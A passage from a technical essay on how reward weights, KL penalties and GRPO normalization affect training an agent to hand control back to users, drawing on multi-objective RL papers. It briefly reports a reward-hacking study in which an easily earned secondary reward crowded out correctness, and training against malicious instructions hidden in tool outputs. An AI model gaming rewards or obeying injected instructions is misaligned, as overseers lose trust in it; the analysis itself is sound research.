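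However, a trained model usually randomizes at each step instead of drawing a policy at the start and sticking to it. Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) proved in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* that the expected returns of such step-by-step policies also form a convex set. They note that researchers had believed for more than a decade that the set was irregular, and trace this belief to Vamplew and colleagues.

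One of the two proofs uses how often a policy takes each action in each situation. To get the policy's expected return, multiply each of these frequencies by the matching reward and add the results. If an agent follows policy A in 60% of episodes and policy C in 40%, its frequencies are a weighted average of the two policies' frequencies. A single policy can reproduce them by choosing each action, in each situation, as often as the mixture does. It then has the same expected returns as the mixture, and the agent doesn't have to remember which policy was picked for the episode.

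Two later proofs describe the set's shape more exactly. Li, Ju and Shroff (2024) showed in *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* that it is a convex polytope, a shape with flat sides and a finite number of corners, and that deterministic policies achieve all the corners. Like the proof by Lu and colleagues, theirs covers tasks without a fixed end in which later rewards count for less. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) proved in *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* that the set is also a convex polytope for episodes with a fixed number of steps, a setting closer to an agent's attempt at a task. All three proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions. A language model with a finite vocabulary and a maximum transcript length meets that condition, although the number of possible transcripts is enormous.

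It follows that every Pareto-optimal outcome is supported. The attainable region is convex and doesn't overlap with the convex set of outcomes that would improve on a given Pareto-optimal point, so a straight line through that point can separate the two. The line's slope gives weights at which no attainable outcome scores higher than the point. If the region had a rounded edge, the only separating line at an extreme point might be vertical or horizontal, which would give one objective a weight of zero. The flat sides of a polytope rule that out, and Qiu and colleagues show that strictly positive weights reach every Pareto-optimal policy when randomization is allowed.

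### Why reaching a point is not the same as choosing it

The mixture at (0.7, 0.4) is supported, but a developer can't select it by setting a weight. At $w = 0.5$, it totals 0.9, as do A, C and every other mixture of the two, so training could end anywhere on the edge between A and C. A alone is best at slightly lower weights and C alone at slightly higher ones.

Lu and colleagues make the general point that almost all weights select a corner, and the few that select an edge don't distinguish between the policies on it. Even if a developer knew the right weight, a tiny numerical error would send training to a corner. They add that many reinforcement learning algorithms favour deterministic policies, which excludes nearly all of the Pareto front in problems like these. Qiu and colleagues illustrate the tie between policies on an edge with two actions worth (0.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.2). At equal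 weights, every mix of the two totals 0.5.

So the three-policy example gave the wrong reason for the missing middle, but a fixed weight still won't produce it. How abrupt the change is depends on how many separate decisions the agent faces. Li and colleagues found that neighbouring corners of the polytope almost always differ in what the policy does in a single situation. Suppose an agent meets ten kinds of situation equally often, with break-even weights of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1.0. At $w = 0.55$, it hands back control in the five situations with break-even weights below 0.55. If the developer doubles the completion reward, all ten break-even weights double, and the agent hands back control in only two. As the completion reward rises, the overall hand-back rate falls in steps of ten percentage points rather than all at once. With thousands of kinds of situation, the steps would be too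 small to notice, and a fixed weight could set the overall rate fairly precisely.

The jump from C to A therefore depends on the agent having to make either all of the hand-backs or none. A trained model might behave like this if it had learned one general habit, such as always asking before it acts, and couldn't easily vary it from case to case.

### When the older argument still holds

Some developers need a deterministic policy. Roijers and colleagues say that deciding medical treatment by coin flip may be inappropriate, and it may also be inappropriate for an agent deciding whether to ask before it deletes a customer's records. Qiu and colleagues confirm that without randomization, a policy like B can be Pareto-optimal and unsupported. A developer can also end up with a deterministic policy unintentionally. If training produces a model that hands back control with probability 0.4 at some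 decision, and the product always uses the model's most likely action, the model never hands back control there.

A deterministic agent can sometimes get round the problem by keeping track of its past actions. The survey gives an example in which three actions are worth (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1) at every step. An agent that alternates between the first two does better than one that always takes the third, if it doesn't discount later rewards too heavily. Likewise, an agent with memory that lasts across tasks could follow A on one task and C on the next, for an average of (0.65, 0.5).

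The proofs cover the full set of policies, so they may not apply to a model that can learn only some of them. *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (Shu, Shang and colleagues, 2024) cites the convexity result to justify training robots with weighted sums. But the network that generates its policies draws them from a small subset of the possible settings, ten-dimensional in the main experiments. The outcomes of that subset need not form a convex set, even if the outcomes of all policies do. The same caution applies to a language model that training can change only in limited ways.

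Finally, the proofs concern expected returns, but a user may care about each episode. Suppose B hands back at 40% of the suitable moments in every episode. The mixture of A and C has the same average but never hands back in 60% of episodes. A user who needs some say in every task has good reason to prefer B, even though the mixture completes more tasks.

Roijers and colleagues show why preferences of this kind don't fit a sum of separate rewards. In their example, the agent's score is the smaller of its two reward totals, and it must choose between an action worth (4, 4) and one worth (0, 5). If it has already collected (5, 0), the (0, 5) action is better because it brings both totals to 5. If it has collected (3, 3), the (4, 4) action is better because it brings both to 7. Similarly, whether an agent should hand control back now may depend on whether it has already done so in this task.

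A developer can often deal with this by changing what the hand-back reward measures. Suppose the reward is 1 for each episode in which the agent hands back at 40% or more of the suitable moments, and 0 otherwise. The three policies then have returns of (0.9, 0), (0.6, 1.0) and (0.4, 1.0). B beats C outright, and it beats A at any hand-back weight above 0.3. The mixture of A and C still has a return of (0.7, 0.4), which no longer beats B. The total is still a weighted sum, but the new reward distinguishes the policy the user wants from a mixture that only matches its average.

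The same mismatch can occur within an episode. Suppose a task has ten points where the agent could hand back control, four of them risky and six routine. One policy hands back at only the four risky points in every episode. A second policy hands back at all ten points in 40% of episodes and at none in the rest. Both average four hand-backs per episode, so they earn the same average reward if every hand-back is worth the same, but the second leaves the user out of 60% of the risky decisions. Changing the weight wouldn't fix this, because the reward counts hand-backs without regard to where they happen. If only hand-backs at the four risky points earned a reward, worth 0.25 each, the first policy would earn 1.0 per episode and the second would average 0.4.

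### Do fixed weights "provably" fail?

In some recent work on language models, researchers justify adjusting weights during training by claiming that fixed weights "provably" fail to capture non-convex Pareto fronts. The claim is correct for deterministic policies, or for a restricted set of policies whose outcomes leave a dent in the front. It is incorrect for a model that samples its outputs and is judged on its average performance, because the front of the full set of policies has no dents. Anyone making the claim about a particular model would need to show which exception applies. A training run that missed the middle isn't enough evidence, since the run may have stopped early or settled at one end of an edge.

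Work on robot control shows how the two explanations can be confused. Ambadkar, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, repeat the standard statement that weighted sums reach only the convex regions of the front. Their own method nevertheless uses a weighted sum, and it found broader fronts than earlier methods on the benchmarks they tried. The main difference is that it computes a separate update for each objective and limits how far each one can move the policy before weighting and combining them. Ambadkar and colleagues found that when the objectives were combined first, opposing signals cancelled 60–65% of the total strength of the advantages.

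Those results suggest that the optimization, not the weighted sum, caused at least some of the missing trade-offs in earlier work. They don't fully separate the two explanations, because limiting each objective's update is itself a nonlinear step, as Ambadkar and colleagues point out. Their method also adds a term that pushes the model to behave differently under different weights.

### How a KL penalty turns the jump into a slide

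Lu and colleagues propose adding a term to the reward so that a fixed weight selects one point on an edge. The term is strongly concave in the policy's action probabilities, meaning that it curves downward enough to have a single peak. One mixture then scores higher than the others, which breaks the tie along the edge. The KL penalty in the original version of GRPO has the same kind of curvature if the reference model gives every option some probability, so it changes how hand-backs respond to the weight.

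The effect is easiest to calculate for a single decision. Let $h$ be the probability that the trained policy hands back and $h_0$ the probability that the reference model does. A hand-back earns $w$ and gives up $D$ of expected completion reward. This $D$ is the break-even weight, $(p - q)R$ in the earlier notation. If $b$ is the strength of the penalty, the best policy maximizes

$$h(w - D) - b\left[h \ln\frac{h}{h_0} + (1-h)\ln\frac{1-h}{1-h_0}\right]$$

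The expression in square brackets is the KL divergence, which is zero when $h = h_0$ and grows as the two probabilities move apart. Setting the derivative with respect to $h$ to zero gives

$$w - D = b\left[\ln\frac{h}{1-h} - \ln\frac{h_0}{1-h_0}\right]$$

and therefore

$$\frac{h}{1-h} = \frac{h_0}{1-h_0}\,\exp\left(\frac{w-D}{b}\right)$$

Training multiplies the odds of handing back by $\exp((w-D)/b)$. When $w$ equals $D$ the factor is 1 and the rate stays where it started. The next table shows the resulting hand-back rates for a reference model that hands back 30% of the time, with $w = 0.3$:

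| Completion value lost ($D$) | $b = 0.5$ | $b = 0.1$ | $b = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 34% | 54% | over 99.9% |
| 0.4 | 26% | 14% | under 0.1% |
| 0.6 | 19% | 2% | under 0.1% |

If a developer doubles and then triples the completion reward, $D$ goes from 0.2 to 0.4 to 0.6. With $b = 0.1$, hand-backs fall from 54% to 14% and then to 2%. The larger completion reward still crowds them out, but the rate declines smoothly and never reaches zero. If the penalty is much weaker, the decline is so steep that it is effectively a jump. A much stronger penalty makes hand-backs decline slowly, but the model also learns less from either reward.

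The penalty lets a developer choose the mixture that was out of reach before. Suppose the choice between following A and following C is one decision, so that $D = 0.5$, and the reference model follows C in 30% of episodes. With $b = 0.1$, a weight of about 0.544 raises that rate to 40%, which gives returns of (0.7, 0.4). The rate is fairly sensitive to the weight, rising from 30% to 54% as the weight goes from 0.5 to 0.6. If $b$ were 0.01, a weight of 0.544 would raise the rate to 97%.

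Following the advice to multiply $w$ by 10 when multiplying the completion reward by 10 keeps the break-even point in place but makes $(w - D)/b$ ten times as large. In the first row of the table, with $b = 0.1$, this would raise the hand-back rate from 54% to almost 100%. To keep the rates the same, the developer also has to multiply $b$ by 10.

A KL penalty spreads hand-backs across situations where they give up little completion reward and situations where they give up a lot, so the agent loses more of that reward than it needs to for the same number of hand-backs. Suppose the three values of $D$ in the table describe three equally common situations. With $b = 0.1$, the agent hands back 23% of the time overall and gives up about 0.058 of completion reward per decision. If it handed back only where $D = 0.2$, it could do so just as often and give up only 0.046. The penalized policy is therefore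 not Pareto-optimal for the two original rewards, and some of its hand-backs happen by chance where the agent would do better to carry on.

The weight needed also depends on the starting rate. When $b = 0.1$, reaching 40% takes a weight 0.044 above $D$ for a model that begins at 30%, but about 0.65 above $D$ for one that begins at 0.1%. If the reference model never hands back control, its odds of doing so are zero, and no weight can raise them because the reward only multiplies the odds.

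## Finding the weight the training algorithm actually applies

The calculations so far have used the weight the developer sets, such as $w = 0.3$, but the weight that GRPO applies in training can differ. Under GRPO, a reward changes the policy only to the extent that it differs between attempts at the same prompt. If every attempt in a group earns the hand-back reward, or none does, the reward has no effect, because subtracting the group mean leaves zero. A fixed weight can therefore have a large influence at one point in training and none at another.

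### How spread enters the update

For attempt $i$ in a group, let $x_i$ be the completion reward and $y_i$ the hand-back reward before weighting. Their group means are $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$, their standard deviations are $s_x$ and $s_y$, and the standard deviation of the total $x_i + wy_i$ is $s$. GRPO computes the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{(x_i - \bar{x}) + w(y_i - \bar{y})}{s}$$

To put the two rewards on a common scale, divide each deviation by that reward's own spread, giving $u_i = (x_i - \bar{x})/s_x$ and $v_i = (y_i - \bar{y})/s_y$. Substituting these into the advantage gives

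$$A_i = \frac{s_x}{s}\,u_i + \frac{w\,s_y}{s}\,v_i$$

*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) proves this identity for any number of rewards and penalties. Each standardized reward is multiplied by its effective weight, which is the written weight times the reward's spread, divided by the spread of the sum.

The identity holds for the group of four attempts from the first section, where $w = 0.2$, two attempts finish the task, and two hand back, including one that does both. Both rewards have a spread of 0.5 and the total has a spread of about 0.51, so the effective weights are 0.98 for completion and 0.196 for hand-backs. Adding or subtracting these weights gives the same advantages as before, ±1.18 and ±0.78.

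Since $w$ also affects $s$, changing it alters both effective weights. Doubling $w$ from 0.2 to 0.4 in this group raises the hand-back's effective weight to 0.37 and lowers completion's to 0.93. Doubling it from 1 to 2 raises the hand-back's only from 0.71 to 0.89, while completion's falls from 0.71 to 0.45. Girgis and colleagues give a general formula for this sensitivity. If $N_x$ and $N_y$ are the parts of the update that come from the two rewards before the division, the update $g$ responds to a small change in $w$ as follows:

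$$\frac{\partial g}{\partial w} = \frac{N_y}{s} - \frac{(N_x + wN_y)\,\mathrm{Cov}(x + wy,\ y)}{s^3}$$

The first term is the effect the developer wants. The second comes from the divisor, and it rescales the completion part along with the hand-back part. The paper's full theorem covers weights that must add up to 1, which links the rewards further. In the paper's gridworld experiment, where the algorithm adjusted the weights during training, the penalties' effective weights were larger and noisier than their written weights. After about 150,000 steps, the goal reward and one of the penalties swapped places in order of importance.

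### What the shared divisor changes

Within one group, the same $s$ divides both reward terms, $x_i - \bar{x}$ and $w(y_i - \bar{y})$, so their ratio stays the same. At $w = 0.3$, a hand-back still adds 0.3 times as much to an attempt's advantage as a completion does. The division does change how much each prompt's group counts relative to others in the batch. *CorrGRPO* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) shows that replacing one positive divisor with another has this effect without changing the direction of each group's reward-driven update.

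The amount that handing back adds to an attempt's advantage can differ greatly between prompts. Suppose $w = 0.3$ and four of eight attempts succeed, while one of the failed attempts hands back. Handing back then adds about 0.64 to that attempt's advantage. On a much harder prompt, all eight attempts fail and one hands back. Only the hand-back reward varies, so $s = ws_y$ and the weight cancels. Handing back now adds 3.02, nearly five times as much, and would add the same amount at $w = 0.003$.

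Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, identify this cancellation as one reason a small weight may not limit the influence of a secondary reward. They trained models on mathematics problems with one reward for correct answers and another for negative answers, although only about 5% of the correct answers were negative. A 1.7-billion-parameter model ended up giving almost all negative answers at every weight they tried on the second reward, from 0.1 to 0.5. Lower weights only delayed this outcome. But a 4-billion-parameter model with a weight of 0.1 gave negative answers only 4% of the time.

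At a weight of 0.1, the smaller model's final policy earned a total of about 0.12. Training on correctness alone produced a policy that would have earned about 0.28, so the takeover did not maximize the weighted sum. However, the model started with low accuracy, so negative answers may have earned more at first even without the division. The experiment therefore doesn't isolate the effect of the divisor, but it shows that an easily earned reward can crowd out the main one even at a small weight. A flat reward for handing back control is also easy to earn.

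Girgis and colleagues saw something similar when they fixed the weights in their gridworld. The agent received a reward of 1 for reaching a goal and a penalty for stepping on lava, which covered a fifth of the squares. They tried penalty weights from 0 to 1, and the smallest positive one, 0.01, was enough to bring lava visits close to their minimum. Cancellation would explain this, because when early attempts all miss the goal, they differ only in their penalties.

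### Three stages of one training run

A yes/no reward that an attempt earns with probability $p$ has a standard deviation of $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. This reaches its maximum of 0.5 when half the attempts earn the reward. *Spend Your Rollouts Where It Counts* (2026) finds that GRPO's update is also strongest at that success rate.

Suppose an agent gets better at its task during training while its hand-backs become rarer. The weights stay at 1 for completion and 0.3 for hand-backs, and we measure each reward's influence as its weight times its standard deviation:

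| Completion rate | Hand-back rate | Completion influence | Hand-back influence | Hand-back share | Groups of eight with a hand-back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.150 | 33% | over 99% |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 0.120 | 19% | 83% |
| 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.042 | 12% | 15% |

The hand-back share falls by almost two-thirds even though the developer changes nothing. Completion has the same influence in the first and last rows, because a reward that 90% of attempts earn varies as much as one that 10% earn. The whole difference between those rows comes from hand-backs becoming rarer. In the middle row, the higher spread of completion also lowers the share, which would have fallen to 23% even if the hand-back rate had stayed at 0.5.

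Increasing the reward per success has a more direct effect because it multiplies the completion spread. If the developer doubles that reward, the shares fall to 20%, 11% and 7%.

These shares describe the strength of the signal, but they don't determine whether hand-backs rise or fall. Consider again a single decision where the agent hands back with probability $h$, earns $w$ for doing so and gives up $D$ of expected completion reward. A small increase in the log-odds of handing back raises $h$ in proportion to $h(1-h)$, so before any division the expected update is proportional to

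$$h(1-h)(w - D)$$

The sign of the update depends only on whether $w$ exceeds the break-even weight $D$. Its size also depends on the factor $h(1-h)$, which falls from 0.25 at a hand-back rate of 50% to about 0.02 at 2%, making the update about thirteen times weaker. Low spread therefore makes a decline in hand-backs harder to reverse, though it doesn't cause the decline. If $D$ exceeds $w = 0.3$ early in training and later drops below it, hand-backs will recover much more slowly from 2% than they would have from 50%.

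The table assumes that every prompt has the same rates. In practice, a developer has to measure the spread within each prompt's group, because pooling the prompts can be misleading. If the agent always hands back on half the prompts and never on the other half, the pooled rate is 50% and the pooled standard deviation is 0.5. But the standard deviation within every group is zero, so the hand-back reward has no influence.

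### When hand-backs become too rare to reinforce

If the agent hands control back in a fraction $h$ of attempts, a group of $G$ independent attempts contains at least one hand-back with probability $1 - (1-h)^G$. *Learning Robust Reasoning through Guided Adversarial Self-Play* (2026) uses this formula for models that rarely recover from a misleading start, and approximates it as $Gh$ when $Gh$ is small. At a 2% hand-back rate, about 85% of groups of eight contain no hand-back ($0.98^8 \approx 0.85$), so those groups cannot reinforce the behaviour.

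Many of these groups still change the policy. With a completion rate of 90%, about 57% of groups of eight contain both successes and failures. If completion and hand-backs are independent, about 48% of all groups contain no hand-backs but produce an update from the completion reward. *F-GRPO* (2026) analyses the same situation for rare correct solutions and finds that an update can move probability away from correct solutions the model didn't sample. An unsampled hand-back could lose probability in the same way, even if the user would have welcomed it.

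All the signal for handing control back comes from the few groups that contain a hand-back, so it is noisy. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that, for yes/no rewards in general, when success is rare, the expected learning signal comes from occasional groups that mix successes and failures, not steadily from every update. It also notes that GRPO's reweighting of rewards depends on the model's current parameters, so it changes throughout training.

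Learning can stop entirely when none of the sampled attempts earns a reward. In *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026), a model had to enter a code by pressing coloured buttons in the right order. For one code, it started with a 60% success rate, and GRPO with 16 attempts per group raised this to 100% within eight updates. For another, groups of 256 attempts contained no successes, so all rewards were zero, and the measured success rate stayed at zero. The task was equally simple for both codes, but they differed in how often the model already produced the right sequence.

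A 2% hand-back rate isn't that extreme. With eight attempts per prompt, about 15 out of 100 prompts would still produce at least one hand-back. With 64 attempts per prompt, as in *DeepSeekMath*, about 73 would. If the rate fell to 0.1%, however, only about 6 would, even with 64 attempts.

### When completion stops varying

When an agent nearly always completes the task, the completion reward varies little. At a 99% completion rate, its standard deviation is only about 0.1. If the agent still hands back control in 20% of attempts, the influence of hand-backs is 0.12 and their share rises to 55%. Even at a 2% hand-back rate, the share is about 30%, compared with 12% when the completion rate was 90%. A higher completion rate can therefore increase the hand-back reward's share even though its weight is fixed.

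Zhu, Su and Liu (2026), in *Can Textual Reasoning Improve the Performance of MLLMs on Fine-grained Visual Classification?*, found that the rewards in one training run had different ranges, improved at different speeds and levelled off at different points. They argue that a format reward that reaches its maximum early can dominate the total and dilute the other rewards. It can dominate the average total, but if every attempt earns it, subtracting the group mean removes it. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, point out that a nearly saturated reward can keep substantial influence if it still varies within groups. At a 99% completion rate, about 8% of groups of eight contain a failure, and completion can still strongly affect the update in those groups.

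When all the other attempts in a group succeed, dividing by the spread can even replace the break-even rule. Suppose seven of eight attempts carry on and succeed, and the eighth asks for permission. If the user approves and the agent finishes, that attempt gets a reward of $1 + w$ and the others get 1. Dividing by the spread then gives it an advantage of +2.65, however small $w$ is. If the user refuses and the task ends, the attempt gets only $w$, and its advantage is −2.65 for any $w$ below 1.

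Averaged over many such groups, training makes the request more likely if users approve more than half the time, whereas the break-even rule requires $w$ to exceed the refusal rate. With a refusal rate of 10%, the rule requires a weight above 0.1, but in these groups 0.01 would be enough. With a refusal rate of 60%, a weight of 0.9 satisfies the rule, yet training would still make the request less likely. The threshold that Bottman and Oblomkov tested would shift this way under standard GRPO. The weight matters again once a group contains other failures, or several requests with different outcomes.

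### Partial credit and changing scores

A developer may replace a yes/no completion reward with partial credit to give the agent more to learn from. Suppose the agent earns 0.1 per correct step, as in the earlier scheme, and scores across attempts at the same task have a standard deviation of 20% of the maximum. The completion spread is 0.2 on a 10-step task and 2 on a 100-step task. With a hand-back rate of 20% and $w = 0.3$, the hand-back share is 38% on the short task and 6% on the long one.

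Partial credit can also reduce the influence of hand-backs on prompts where every attempt fails. Under a yes/no reward, hand-backs have the most influence in these groups because nothing else varies. If the eight failed attempts receive partial scores with a standard deviation of 0.2, unrelated to whether they hand back, a single hand-back adds about 1.3 to the advantage instead of 3.02.

Small differences in partial credit can also have outsized effects. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) compares yes/no rewards with averaged rewards for groups of eight attempts at a recommendation task. When a group contains both yes and no rewards, their standard deviation is between 0.33 and 0.5, so dividing by it changes the scaling by a factor of at most 1.51. With averaged rewards, a recommendation that one of 40 people named can receive the same advantage as one that all 40 named, if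 it is the only difference in its group. One run with averaged rewards diverged after about 850 steps, but another that controlled output length trained normally, so the 40-fold amplification is a worst case.

This means trivial differences in progress can determine the update when all attempts at a prompt are otherwise alike. But if one attempt hands back and the others differ only slightly in partial credit, its reward of 0.3 will be much larger than those differences.

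Rewards from a model have no fixed spread either. Suppose a grader scores the quality of each hand-back from 0 to 1. The scores might have a standard deviation of 0.25 early in training and only 0.05 later, when most of the agent's questions are good. At the same written weight, the reward's influence would fall to a fifth of what it was. It could also rise if a new version of the grader used more of the scale. The developer has to measure the spread again after any such change, even if the average score looks the same.

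### Correlation between completion and hand-backs

Both the divisor and the advantages depend on whether the attempts that hand back also tend to succeed. Hu and colleagues start from the fact that the variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. With $\rho$ as the correlation between completion and hand-back rewards,

$$s^2 = s_x^2 + w^2s_y^2 + 2w\rho\,s_xs_y$$

Rewards that rise together make the divisor larger and the group's update smaller, while conflicting rewards do the opposite. But a reward with a large scale can outweigh these effects. In an example by Hu and colleagues with four attempts and three rewards, two rewards have a correlation of 0.98, and the third is nearly unrelated to either. The third varies on a much larger scale, so its variance alone makes up 91.1% of the total.

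Suppose half the attempts at a prompt succeed, a fifth of all attempts hand control back, and $w = 0.3$. The divisor is 0.45 if every attempt that hands back fails, 0.51 if the two rewards are unrelated, and 0.57 if every attempt that hands back succeeds. A prompt where every attempt that hands back fails therefore gets an update about 26% larger than one where every such attempt succeeds.

The effect on the direction of training is more important. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, derive the correlation between each reward and the advantage in a large group. For the hand-back reward it is

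$$\frac{w\,s_y + \rho\,s_x}{s}$$

This adds to the effective weight what the hand-back reward gains or loses through its link with completion. In the three cases above it comes to −0.29, +0.23 and +0.65. All three have the same written weight and hand-back share (19%), yet training makes hand-backs less likely in the first case and more likely in the other two. The negative value agrees with the break-even rule. If no attempt that hands back succeeds, 62.5% of the attempts that carry on must succeed, and the lost completion reward of 0.625 exceeds 0.3.

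Hu and colleagues' method, CorrGRPO, replaces the covariances in the divisor with correlations. The rewards and their written weights stay the same, so the direction of the reward update for a given prompt doesn't change. The method mainly changes the balance between prompts. In the earlier example, half the attempts succeed in the first group and all fail in the second. Under GRPO, a hand-back added 0.64 to the advantage in the first group and 3.02 in the second. Under CorrGRPO, it would add about 0.27 and 0.30, so the impossible prompt would no longer dominate.

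Hu and colleagues tested the method on agents that earned one reward for completing the user's task and an equal one for resisting malicious instructions hidden in tool outputs. On a benchmark not used for training, a 7-billion-parameter model's joint score for usefulness and security was 31.4% with GRPO and 47.9% with CorrGRPO. An 8-billion-parameter model's score was only slightly higher with CorrGRPO, at 58.6% compared with 57.4%, and was slightly lower on the benchmark used for training. The results suggest that the balance between prompts can matter, though CorrGRPO also changes the overall size of the updates, which could account for some of the difference. Neither change would reinforce handing control back if no response in the group does so.

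### Measuring which reward dominates

*Two is better than one* (Joarder, Sikdar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much each of two rewards contributed to the update during a training run. The run trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems without giving it the correct answers. One reward measured how many of the model's seven attempts at a problem agreed on the answer, with a small bonus for correct formatting. The other, called self-certainty, measured how confident the model was in each token it produced. Both rewards had a written weight of 0.5.

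At each training step, Joarder and colleagues split the loss into the parts due to each reward and measured how strongly each part would change the probabilities of the sampled tokens. When they added the rewards before normalizing, as GRPO does, the self-certainty part's effect was 10 to 20 times larger than the other's throughout training. The two effects were similar in size when they normalized each reward separately before adding.

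The model also performed worse when one reward dominated. Its accuracy on grade-school mathematics peaked at 69.4% and fell to 46.5% by step 280, while under separate normalization it peaked at 73.0% and fell to 67.2%. Only the order of normalization differed. This accuracy gap is more informative than the ratio of the two rewards' gradients. Both rewards affect the same tokens through the same formula, so that ratio largely reflects the ratio of their spreads, which the identity already predicts. The gradient ratio was also measured only at the token probabilities, and it could differ somewhat for the model's parameters.

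Dropping the division by $s$ doesn't remove this kind of dominance. Ichihara and colleagues gave an agent 50 actions to choose from and three noisy rewards, with standard deviations of roughly 10, 1 and 0.1. GRPO and a version of it without the division both learned slowly or failed on the two less variable rewards. All three rewards had the same best action on average, so the agent never had to sacrifice one for another. The noise in the most variable reward hid the information in the other two. A noisy completion reward could hide the value of a hand-back in the same way, even where asking would help the agent finish the task.

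## Which objective loses in multi-reward experiments

Published experiments with two or more rewards differ in which objective loses. In some the secondary reward disappeared, in others the main task suffered first, and in one everything got worse. None of these experiments rewarded handing back control. Their secondary rewards were for things like correct formatting, short answers or code that runs without errors, so any conclusion about hand-backs is an inference.

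### Different results with the same advantage

The most detailed comparison comes from researchers at NVIDIA. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, begin with a problem that arises when GRPO adds rewards before normalizing them. Suppose the model makes two attempts at a prompt and can earn two yes/no rewards, each worth 1. If one attempt earns nothing and the other earns one reward, their advantages are −0.71 and +0.71. If the second attempt earns both rewards, the advantages are still −0.71 and +0.71, because dividing by the spread removes the size of the gap. (The standard deviation here is the sample version, which divides by one less than the number of attempts. The version used in earlier sections would give −1 and +1.)

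The GDPO method uses decoupled normalization, which rescales each reward by its own mean and spread within the group and then adds the results. An attempt that wins on one reward now gets +0.71, and one that wins on both gets +1.41. A final step normalizes the sums across the whole batch so that the updates don't grow with the number of rewards.

Decoupling doesn't always distinguish attempts that earn different rewards. Liu and colleagues also describe three attempts in which two earn only the first reward and one earns only the second, so each totals 1. GRPO gives all three an advantage of zero, and they argue that GDPO does not. Each reward does produce non-zero values on its own, but at equal weights the two sets of values are opposites and cancel when added. The same would happen at equal weights to an agent that either completes the task or hands back control in every attempt, but never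 does both.

With unequal weights, GDPO multiplies each normalized reward by its weight before adding them up, so the written weight is also the effective weight within any group where both rewards vary. In the earlier example with $w = 0.3$ and one hand-back among eight attempts, the hand-back counted nearly five times as much when all attempts failed as when half succeeded. With GDPO's decoupled normalization, it adds 0.91 to the advantage in both groups before the batch step.

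This also changes the break-even rule. In a large group, training favours handing back when $w$ plus the correlation between the two rewards is positive. Written in terms of $D$, the expected completion reward that a hand-back gives up, the condition is

$$w > D\,\frac{s_y}{s_x}$$

where $s_y$ and $s_x$ are again the spreads of the hand-back and completion rewards. If the developer doubles the completion reward, $D$ and $s_x$ both double and the threshold stays the same. A larger reward per success therefore can't crowd out hand-backs under this method.

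Greater skill at the task can still crowd out handing control back. Suppose a fifth of attempts hand control back and all of those fail the task. If 62.5% of the other attempts succeed, $w$, the weight on handing back, must exceed 0.5 to prevent this. If 90% succeed, it must exceed 0.8.

### A secondary reward that vanished

Liu and colleagues first tested the method on tool calling. The model earned a format reward of 0 or 1 for putting its reasoning, tool calls and answer in the required structure, and a correctness reward between −3 and 3 for matching the right tools and parameters. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for 100 steps with four attempts per prompt, and averaged the benchmark results over five runs:

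| Training method | Correct format | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.7% | 17.9% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 30.2% |
| GRPO without division by the spread | 0% | 29.3% |
| GDPO | 80.7% | 32.8% |

The third row is the clearest case of a secondary objective losing. During training, that version earned about as much correctness reward as GDPO, but the model never learned the format and lost the little compliance it started with.

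Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to instability. The arithmetic in the previous section suggests a more specific cause, though they didn't test it. Dividing by the spread gives more weight to groups whose attempts differ only in format. Without the division, those groups have little influence compared with groups where correctness varies by several points. Groups that differ only in format would also have been uncommon at first. If the starting rate of correct formatting, 4.7%, held in training, only about 18% of groups of four contained a correctly formatted attempt.

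GDPO produced the best scores on both goals, so the two didn't conflict. The format reward lost because it was small and the model rarely earned it at the start. A reward for handing back control could lose in the same way, even where asking helps the agent finish the task.

### A secondary reward that won

In mathematics the outcome was the reverse. The model earned 1 for a correct answer and 1 for keeping its response within 4,000 tokens. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, both GRPO and GDPO brought the length reward close to its maximum within about 100 steps, while correctness fell. Correctness then recovered, more strongly under GDPO. Under GRPO, correctness began to decline again after about 400 steps, while the longest responses got longer.

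Liu and colleagues then asked whether a lower weight on length would protect correctness. They kept the correctness weight at 1 and trained a 7-billion-parameter model at four length weights. On AIME, a hard mathematics competition, the results were:

| Length weight | GRPO accuracy | GRPO over limit | GDPO accuracy | GDPO over limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 55.4% | 85.6% | 55.4% | 85.6% |
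| 1.0 | 50.2% | 2.1% | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| 0.75 | 51.2% | 2.5% | 54.4% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 | 52.1% | 2.3% | 53.8% | 0.8% |
| 0.25 | 53.3% | 4.9% | 54.7% | 3.9% |

Halving the weight barely changed the share of responses over the limit. The share rose clearly only at a weight of 0.25, and even then almost all responses stayed short. GRPO's accuracy improved a little with each cut, so the weight had some effect.

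They attribute this to the model pursuing the easier reward first, whatever the weights, which fits the early dip in correctness. Correctness then recovered while the length reward stayed near its maximum, so the goals were less opposed than the first 100 steps suggested. The model probably learned to cut its responses short before it learned to reason in less space. Even before training, the 7-billion-parameter model stayed within the length limit in about 46% of its responses, averaged over five benchmarks.

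But the break-even rule explains much of the insensitivity to weight without assuming that one objective is easier. At a length weight of 1.0, GRPO brought an additional 83.5% of AIME responses under the limit and lost 5.2 percentage points of accuracy, or about 0.06 of correctness reward for each response shortened. All four weights were well above 0.06, so shortening responses raised the weighted sum at every one of them. The true loss may be larger, since a model trained on correctness alone might have improved on 55.4%. Across the five benchmarks, however, average accuracy did not fall (68.0% before training and 68.3% after), so on most problems shortening the response reduced accuracy little or not at all.

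The length reward dominated because the model could earn it easily and rarely lost much other reward by doing so. Changing the weights had a more predictable effect once Liu and colleagues gave the length reward only for correct answers.

### What a third reward takes away

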